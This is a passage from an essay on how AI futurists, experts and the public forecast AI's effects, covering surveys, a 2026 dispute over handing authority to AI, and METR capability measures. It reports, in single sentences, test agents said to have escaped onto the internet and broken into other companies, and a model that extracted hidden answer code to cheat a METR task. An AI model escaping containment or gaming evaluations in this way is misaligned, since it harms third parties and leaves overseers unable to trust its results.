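The enthusiasts who attended the AGI conferences expected human-level AI only ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers did. The two groups differed much more about what would come next. The enthusiasts put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI at 90 per cent, while the most-cited researchers put it at 50 per cent. Almost half of the enthusiasts, but none of the most-cited researchers, thought that copying a brain into a computer might contribute to human-level AI.

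Selection cannot explain the whole table. The participants in the philosophy conference were often critical of large claims about AI, yet they gave existential catastrophe more than twice the probability that the most-cited authors did. The survey also cannot show whether the AGI conferences attracted believers or produced them. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences for two of the four groups, whose members therefore knew who was asking, and 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply. (Surveys since 2024 have reached much larger samples of experts.)

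Older polls in the same paper show what the rest of the field thought. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 respondents said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. But the idea of a machine takeover was already familiar to the field. When a poll in the early 1970s asked British and American computer scientists about it, about half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The futurists added a community in which people thought about that risk for years.

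Members of the community shared a language because they had read the same works, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A word such as "foom" could stand for a long argument. This language carries assumptions. P(doom) is the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and anyone who answers the question "What's your p(doom)?" has already accepted that the possibility deserves a number. Teslo (2026), who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, writes in *Handing over humanity* that people there discuss p(doom) constantly and that many put it at 10 per cent or more.

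Hardly anyone can check every step of the case for AI risk, so people also rely heavily on friends they trust. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures, has followed him for over a decade and calls him one of the most calibrated and thoughtful people he has met. It is sensible to give weight to such a person's views, but if twelve friends all rely on Christiano, their agreement is little more evidence than his opinion alone. People can also feel pressure to agree. One effective altruist wrote that his social circle expected him simply to accept Soares's criticism of a well-known method for estimating AI risk.

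The belief has also been good for careers. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and thinks that being "agi pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming, has been the best single predictor of success for decades. People who bet on AI early now have the senior jobs and choose whom to hire, while those who doubted it and left for other fields are no longer there to disagree.

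Laboratory staff also use systems that nobody outside has seen. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that internal models had made employees wonder whether some of those models could ever be released safely. A member of the public who judges AI by a free chatbot has different evidence from these employees, so the two might disagree even if they reasoned the same way.

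Technical knowledge seems to have had less effect on people outside the community and its laboratories. *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (Hautala and Heino, 2023) reports interviews from 2018 and 2019 with 35 people who worked on AI or robotics outside the leading companies. These practitioners did not foresee how fast AI would develop and spread. On average, they expected people and AI to live together well, but were more pessimistic about the power of large corporations. Nobody asked staff at the leading companies the same questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

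### The view from inside Anthropic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the belief as someone who holds it in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He began with a graph that combines AI systems' scores on more than forty tests. He said that other people see some lines going up, but he feels vertigo because he knows what lies behind them.

He then described his own use of AI. In the summer of 2023 it checked his work for typos. Two years later it persuaded him to go back to therapy. Recently he had an AI system search ten years of his newsletter for data on AI research and graph it. When he asked for twenty more graphs, it read a few hundred papers and made them, including some based on work he had never seen. He knew from experience that this would have taken him weeks.

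Clark, a founder of Anthropic, was on paternity leave from November 2025 to late February. While he was away, the company released a new model. He tried it in his spare time and knew it was good, but he did not realise how much it had changed the company. Some colleagues had stopped writing code and spent their days managing the model's work. If a founder could lose track in three months, it is understandable that people who have never worked there don't know about these changes.

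He expects that within two years, possibly sooner, an AI system will be able to develop its own successor, although his list of dated predictions puts this in December 2028. He thinks a machine economy might then separate from the human one, and ten years of progress might happen in one year. He says a coordinated worldwide slowdown would probably be good, and asks himself, "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?"

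Clark challenged the audience to "Tell me how the world stays normal". Karnofsky had also moved the burden of proof onto people who expect an ordinary future, but he used a timeline of the galaxy rather than his own working week. At least a partial answer to Clark is that few workplaces could change faster than Anthropic, a young company whose main work is software and whose staff can use its best models before anyone else. A hospital may take many years to change as much as Anthropic did during Clark's leave, so many of the people he accuses of denial, like the nurse, have seen nothing like it where they work.

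### Religion, ideology, business or foresight

Outsiders have explained the community in less flattering ways. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular writing on AI and robotics with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. In both, people feel out of place in the present, expect a new world to replace it, and look forward to living there in purified bodies, which for the AI writers are computers. In 2007, a critic had already made a cruder version of the comparison on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us*, calling Yudkowsky a "High Priest awaiting the arrival of the Robot God".

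Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws a secular parallel with environmentalism. Its two writers spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims about them, and they sensibly recommend doing the same for AI, which they agree is dangerous in some ways. The religious comparison helps explain why the idea of a singularity attracts people, but it doesn't show whether one is coming, since descriptions of nuclear war, a real danger, also sound like scripture.

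In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL and described them as an ideology. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, drive the race to build AGI, and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. The movements do share people and institutions, as the route from the Extropians list to LessWrong shows. But the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, and a forecast's origins do not make it false. Their stronger objection is that engineers test a device against a stated purpose, which they cannot do for a system that is supposed to do everything.

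Others see a sales pitch. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), who had listened to companies for years, disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere. Teslo also thinks the belief is sincere. The history supports them, since Yudkowsky was predicting the singularity on a mailing list long before anyone could get rich from it.

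Sincerity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains much as Barkett does that technology "prophets" call superintelligence inevitable and themselves indispensable. That belief is profitable even for people who hold it honestly. The sceptics have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found industry insiders and political groups promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign.

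The futurists explain their expectations by saying they saw something early. A year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) pointed to AI agents that automated hours of programming, models that could hack like a nation state, and OpenAI's test agents, which escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the futurists have foresight, their forecasts should beat those of equally informed people outside the network. Their forecasts of AI's capabilities have been much better than those of the 100 researchers who said "more than fifty years" or "never" in 2006. They have been less accurate about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky's 1999 scenario had self-improving code and a badly guarded laboratory bringing about radical change before anyone could react,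 but AI has instead progressed visibly over years in enormous data centres. The futurists' success in predicting capabilities also doesn't test their forecast of extinction.

If the religious explanation is right, believers will keep their faith when predicted dates pass. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, has already warned that a normal 2027 would not discredit people who thought an upheaval possible. He compares them with Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 and would have deserved to lose only a little credibility if Hillary Clinton had won. That is correct for a single forecast, but over many forecasts, about a fifth of the events given a 20 per cent chance should happen. Someone who keeps postponing the date without becoming less confident has stopped learning from the evidence.

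One could test the commercial explanation by looking at what people say when saying it costs them money, as it did for a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. Private documents would also help, because an executive who was only marketing fear would have no reason to express it to colleagues. For ideology and selection, the best test would be to give outsiders who share none of the community's philosophy several months with unreleased models. The closer their expectations moved to those of the staff, the stronger the evidence would be that contact with the technology, rather than the philosophy, explains the staff's views.

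### Who should be in charge

By the autumn of 2026, part of the argument had shifted from what AI will do to what people should let it do. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry agree because this outcome seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus.

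In the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball says that insiders mostly leave this expectation unspoken or whisper it. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to let the AI systems run it. If every company does this, people lose control of the economy without having voted to give it up.

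An employee of a large AI laboratory casually told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He was more afraid that everyone would die. Other people she met considered such a "handover" one of the better outcomes.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so her article does not establish how many employees agree. She also quoted several remarks by Amodei and an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In February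 Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Rival executives had been attacking the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Altman as saying that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors". Wes Moore, the governor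 of Maryland, pointed out that in the Book of Genesis God gives dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots.

Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should trade self-determination for efficiency. He thought this applied "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting an AI system drive a car or design a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He thought such automation could save many lives, but he might want limits on AI systems that build their successors, and slower deployment where jobs are at risk. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating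 slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, though he did defend one of them, about autonomous weapons. Castro thought the executives might be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggested. Mowshowitz called the Axios framing uncharitable and confirmed that the post matched Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams, who had already argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruism was too open to handing the future to AI, was unconvinced by the disavowal. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), he wrote that support for a handover could reasonably be inferred from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He cited Teslo's estimate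 that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and said that the general public strongly opposes it.

On 30 November OpenAI, the company behind several of the attacks, set out its position in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control a system that nobody could understand, even if it behaved perfectly. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

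Moore's objection would apply even if every forecast made inside the laboratories came true. A person can expect machines to become wiser than any parliament and still refuse to be governed by them, as Amodei says he does. It is less clear that Amodei's distinction between giving machines tasks and letting them govern would last in practice. In Ball's imaginary company, nobody hands over the power to govern, but the owners automate one task after another, each for a good reason, until people have little left to decide.

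## The same questions put to experts and the public: Pew and the LEAP panel

The executives and campaigners who argue about a handover are few, and their expectations are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think, let alone most Americans. Two organisations have asked AI experts and the public the same questions. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, did so in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events and how accurately, has done so regularly since summer 2025.

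### Twenty years ahead, as seen in 2024

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Among the public, 35 per cent expected a negative effect, 33 per cent expected good and bad effects in equal measure, and 16 per cent were unsure.

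The gaps were widest on work and the economy. Among the experts, 73 per cent thought AI would improve how people do their jobs and 69 per cent thought it would help the economy, compared with 23 and 21 per cent of the public. Someone could doubt either benefit because they expect AI to do a lot of harm or because they expect it to have little effect. The question about productivity is less ambiguous. In response, 74 per cent of experts but only 17 per cent of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive. So most Americans were not convinced that AI would raise productivity, which is the main economic benefit AI companies promise.

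The public was more pessimistic about employment as a whole, with 64 per cent expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, compared with 39 per cent of experts. It was not consistently more pessimistic about particular occupations. Nearly three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers, and about six in ten expected fewer journalists. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62 against 33 per cent) and more likely to expect fewer lawyers, while the public worried more about teachers and doctors. The experts' answers are consistent if they expect new jobs to replace many of the old ones, much as Autor's argument would suggest. The public's answers are harder to reconcile. Perhaps many people feel that AI threatens jobs in general without having considered which ones, and 21 per cent said they did not know what would happen to truck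 drivers.

Experts were optimistic about AI in some other areas, but they shared the public's pessimism about its effects on politics and journalism. Only 11 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for elections, and about half or more of each group expected it to harm both elections and the news.

On one question the public expected more of AI than the experts did. Forty per cent of Americans thought it likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years, while 48 per cent of experts thought this unlikely. Films may be part of the reason, since they have given people a detailed picture of machines with a will of their own but hardly any of machines that raise output in an office. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words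 mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that she could not remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone.

The two groups also disagree about the present. Nearly 80 per cent of the experts believed that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27 per cent of adults said so. Some of this difference arises because people do not always know when they are using AI. Yam thinks this also makes AI unlike the internet, which people chose to use. In a 1999 poll, 62 per cent said they liked having so much information within reach, so the public has not been equally uneasy about every new digital technology.

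### The Technological Richter Scale

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) mostly give dates and probabilities, which are easier to check later than opinions. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

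In that wave, panellists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using Nate Silver's ten-level scale for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10, the technology of the epoch, is for something comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist gave every level a probability, with the total adding up to 100 per cent.

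| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level by 2040, asked in summer 2025 (mean) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected level by 2040, asked in spring 2026 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median year) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Forecasts with the same mean level can differ on how likely a weird future is. Someone certain of level 8 and someone split evenly between levels 6 and 10 both have a mean of 8, but only the second gives a weird future an even chance. On average, experts gave 35 per cent to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10, so the top two levels together also received 35 per cent. Because the institute has used the industrial revolution as an example of level 9, that combined 35 per cent is roughly the probability that experts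 give to transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, by 2040.

That figure is surprisingly high. On average, a broad panel of specialists is at least as bold as Karnofsky was about automated research in 2021, when he admitted that his thesis sounded like science fiction. But a minority who are nearly certain can pull up an average, so the typical expert may give transformative AI less than a one-in-three chance.

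All three groups raised their forecasts over the nine months, though the public raised theirs only slightly. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Among participants who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15 per cent raised it by more than a level, and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a level, so they now expected AI to matter much less.

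Panellists also forecast when artificial general intelligence might arrive. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

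In the panel's first three waves, in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71 per cent of comparable cases and more in 21 per cent. For instance, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12 per cent.

### How the eight-hour forecast is doing

The forecast about eight-hour tasks can already be tested, because it refers to a measure that the research nonprofit METR updates regularly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length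 at which the curve gives the system an 80 per cent chance of success.

An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do anyone's job for a day. The times come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knew the project might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

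When the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was about an hour and a half. The three groups expected it to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast of three hours for December.

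Measurement has become harder since then. In June, METR (2026) found that its reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. On 20 November, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment that used a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

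If that week refers to an even chance of success, the 80 per cent horizon is much shorter. But going from 3.1 hours to eight takes only about 1.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend from the May reading would have reached eight hours in early October 2026. AI has therefore probably reached the milestone on this kind of task, or come very close, about two years before the superforecasters' median date, four before the experts' and eleven before the public's.

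The panel's answers imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours only in 2030, so a little over one doubling would take at least three years. The public expected it to take about ten years. Some panellists may have had reasons to think the trend would break, and others may have shown exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling.

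The panel's experts were too cautious about mathematics as well. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved using AI in November 2026.

Results from real work give less support to the forecasts of fast progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents succeeded at 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. Naam calculates from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows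 for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so unclear instructions are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

METR's new tasks are further evidence of this. Faisal writes that when METR asked AI systems to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. A forecaster who said 2037 was badly wrong about the benchmark, but may have been picturing something closer to a day's work in an office, and it is too early to say whether 2037 is wrong for that.

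### Good, bad and disastrous

The LEAP panel also found the public less hopeful than the experts. It found that 58 per cent of experts, compared with 37 per cent of the public, thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. The gap was similar for solving problems. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

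In the Pew survey, 35 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, compared with 20 per cent of experts. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the report on the LEAP panel's ninth wave, found the reverse. The institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35 per cent among the public, 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters.

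The questions differ enough that both results could be right. People can answer the question about "major harm to humans" by judging AI as a whole, so someone who dislikes where it is going can agree without having any event in mind. Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology that may run power grids and weapons. An engineer can think such an accident probable and still expect AI to do far more good than harm, as most people do about aviation. The public expects less from AI in general, and a system that does less has fewer chances to cause a spectacular failure. The public's pessimism is mainly about jobs, skills and trust. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent of the public said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, while about half of the experts expected to do so one day.

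Experts did not dismiss larger catastrophes either. The ninth wave asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10 per cent, and if progress is slow, at 2 per cent. (Polls on outright extinction ask for something more extreme, and most put the question to the public alone.)

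### Machines that feel

Digital minds are among the strangest futures that AI futurists discuss. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked both groups when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view.

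The survey used two versions of the question, apparently giving each to half of the participants. One version gave dates and asked for probabilities, and the other gave probabilities and asked for dates. In the first, the median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance of such a system by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100, while the public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. In the second, both groups gave 2050 as the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent. When the team combined the two versions, it found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts.

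The agreement between researchers and the public has limits. Participants who had to give a date could not answer "never", which probably made their dates too early. When asked separately for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, the median researcher said 10 per cent and the median member of the public said 25 per cent. Answers also varied widely within each group, so the matching medians are as much a coincidence as a sign of a shared view.

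The public expects less automation, less scientific progress and less productivity from AI than experts do, but about as much subjective experience. Its views on which abilities require subjective experience may connect these answers. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. No majority of researchers thought so for any ability on the list. Someone who believes a judge must have subjective experience will not expect AI judges until AI has it, whereas a researcher might expect them decades earlier.

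The public and researchers considered AI systems with subjective experience about equally likely, but they disagreed about what to do. Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 17 per cent agreed and 59 per cent disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted immediate regulation, while researchers were evenly divided.

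### Who counts as an expert, and who as the public

The two surveys define experts differently. Pew recruited people who research or work on AI from among authors and presenters at AI conferences. LEAP's original experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The labour economist who doubts that whole jobs will disappear would therefore count as an expert for LEAP but as a member of the public for Pew. This may matter little in practice, because the institute found hardly any systematic differences between its four kinds of expert. Only 7.8 per cent of the comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

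The sex ratio of the expert group matters more. Among Pew's experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56 per cent, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 per cent, so the sex ratio explains perhaps six or seven points of the 39-point gap with the public. Female experts were still more hopeful than men in the general public, of whom 22 per cent expected a positive effect. Superforecasters may be even more heavily male, since men made up about 95 per cent of those in the institute's separate study of AI's economic effects.

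LEAP's public sample is less typical than Pew's. It consists largely of people who had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few pensioners, but not for having people who enjoy answering questions about the future. This probably affected the results. In Pew's survey, 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 42 per cent in LEAP's. The surveys were two years apart and worded somewhat differently, but the experts' share was almost the same, at 56 per cent in Pew's and 57.5 per cent in LEAP's. If the sample is the main cause, LEAP understates how much ordinary Americans differ from experts on both the speed of AI progress and its benefits.

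The economic study offers a way to find out why the groups disagree. It put questions about growth, productivity, employment and wealth inequality to economists and other specialists, and also recruited 401 members of the public through an online research platform. Participants forecast what would happen if AI progressed rapidly, as well as what they expected overall. An invented example from the study shows the use of this. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects the economy to grow by 8 per cent a year if it happens and 2 per cent if it does not. Another gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 per cent or 2.4 per cent. Their overall forecasts are:

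0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 per cent
0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76 per cent

If the second forecaster gave rapid progress the same probability as the first but changed nothing else, the second forecast would rise to 3.84 per cent, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The two therefore disagree mainly about AI and less about economics. A pollster who asked the nurse and the researcher only for their overall forecasts for 2040 could not tell which kind of disagreement they had.

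### A percentage that was not a probability

In November 2025 critics found a fault in one of LEAP's most quotable results. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23 per cent chance. But it had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality.

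The probability of a scenario is different from the share of the panel that will choose it. If a panellist is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that about a quarter of the panel will round up, the right answer for "rapid" is about 25 per cent, even though the panellist sees no chance of the rapid scenario as described. The question also does not make clear whether someone who thinks there is a 51 per cent chance of an unmistakable singularity should answer 51 or 100.

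The institute defended the design, which lets it reward panellists for accuracy even though no official body will declare which scenario came true. It accepted that the wording of the result was misleading, and by early December it had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The later question about artificial general intelligence also depends on what panellists will agree in future, but it avoids the confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

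The critics also complained that the slow-progress scenario was too ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher. Someone who expected less had to choose this scenario anyway, and might have adjusted their idea of "slow" to fit. The institute replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Given what AI could do by late 2026, the complaint is now much weaker for software, but not for household robots.

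### The missing futurists

Despite their faults, both surveys suggest that the public expects AI to change the world less, and more slowly, than experts do, and expects the results to be worse on balance. We can't learn much about AI futurists from either survey, because neither reports them as a group. Only 20 of LEAP's original experts worked at the five leading AI companies it listed, and not everyone who works there is a futurist. Other futurists are probably among the policy specialists, but their forecasts are combined with those of the other experts in the medians.

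Futurists' public statements suggest how widely views vary around those medians. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine added that even in their community, most people expect the most extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The median forecast from LEAP's experts that spring was that artificial general intelligence, which many futurists regard as the beginning of an intelligence explosion, would probably arrive around 2050 if it came this century.

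Some of that distance reflects six months of news, including a METR report that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. (Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.) But the difference between 2027 and 2050 is far larger than the seven years that separated experts from the public on eight-hour tasks. The typical AI expert may be closer to the nurse than to Kokotajlo on when the world might become unrecognisable.

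## How laypeople picture AI futures: sixty interviews in Budapest

Two people who tell a pollster that AI is very likely to cause major harm may picture different things, one killer robots and the other a cousin who has lost her job. A survey counts them together in the third of Americans who give that answer. To find out what people picture, Vicsek and Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, interviewed sixty students for between half an hour and an hour each.

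The students were 19 to 23 years old and came from several universities in the city. Vicsek and Pinter left out anyone taking a science or technology degree or working in IT, because they wanted people without professional knowledge of AI. They interviewed thirty students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and another thirty between October 2024 and February 2025.

Each student described a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, without having to consider whether either would happen. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected. With most questionnaires, researchers can't distinguish the futures people expect from those they only imagine. Someone who describes a war against robots may be afraid of one, or may only be remembering a film.

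### Vivid disasters and tidy kitchens

Students readily described disasters. One imagined a world where "everything is in flames, and you're running away", with people fighting robots and then living under a robot dictatorship. He thought it came from a film but didn't know which. Others named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the series *Black Mirror*, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title as shorthand and left the interviewer to fill in the rest.

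The students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. Most only briefly mentioned hopes such as better schools and hospitals, cures for diseases, and robots that would take over dangerous jobs. The most common theme was an easier life, in which robots would cook, clean and wash the dishes. One student extrapolated from robot vacuum cleaners to a house that obeys spoken commands. A few students gave detailed descriptions, but many of the good futures resembled the present, with better appliances and much the same society.

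Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. Someone describing a disaster can borrow a plot from a film, including its villains and turning points. Far fewer popular films show AI making society better, and the students mentioned hardly any hopeful fiction.

One of the students suggested another possible explanation, which is that a future in which everyone is content offers little drama. If that is the reason, people would find it just as hard to describe an ideal school or an ideal marriage, and the gap would have little to do with AI. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask about another subject for comparison. An experiment could test their explanation by showing some students a detailed good future and then asking them to invent a different one.

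More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe. Some of those who chose the good one seemed to be expressing a hope. One explained that he wanted it to happen and assumed it was more likely.

As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They report that a backcasting exercise with AI experts produced the rich, debatable vision that the students lacked. They also warn that technology companies could use attractive visions to make their own plans look like shared goals.

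### Influence without belief

Fifty of the sixty students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only fifteen said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Another knew about machine takeovers from friends and jokes on the internet.

Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. They usually thought that films exaggerate a real problem to hold an audience, so a milder version might well occur. A typical student could describe the fall of civilisation in some detail, but the students thought the worst outcomes improbable and put them one or two centuries away. Helpful household machines seemed achievable to them, and a typical student expected a robot that does the washing-up.

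This counts against the idea that films simply frighten the public. A few students found the films so one-sided that it made them more hopeful about AI. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot they know.

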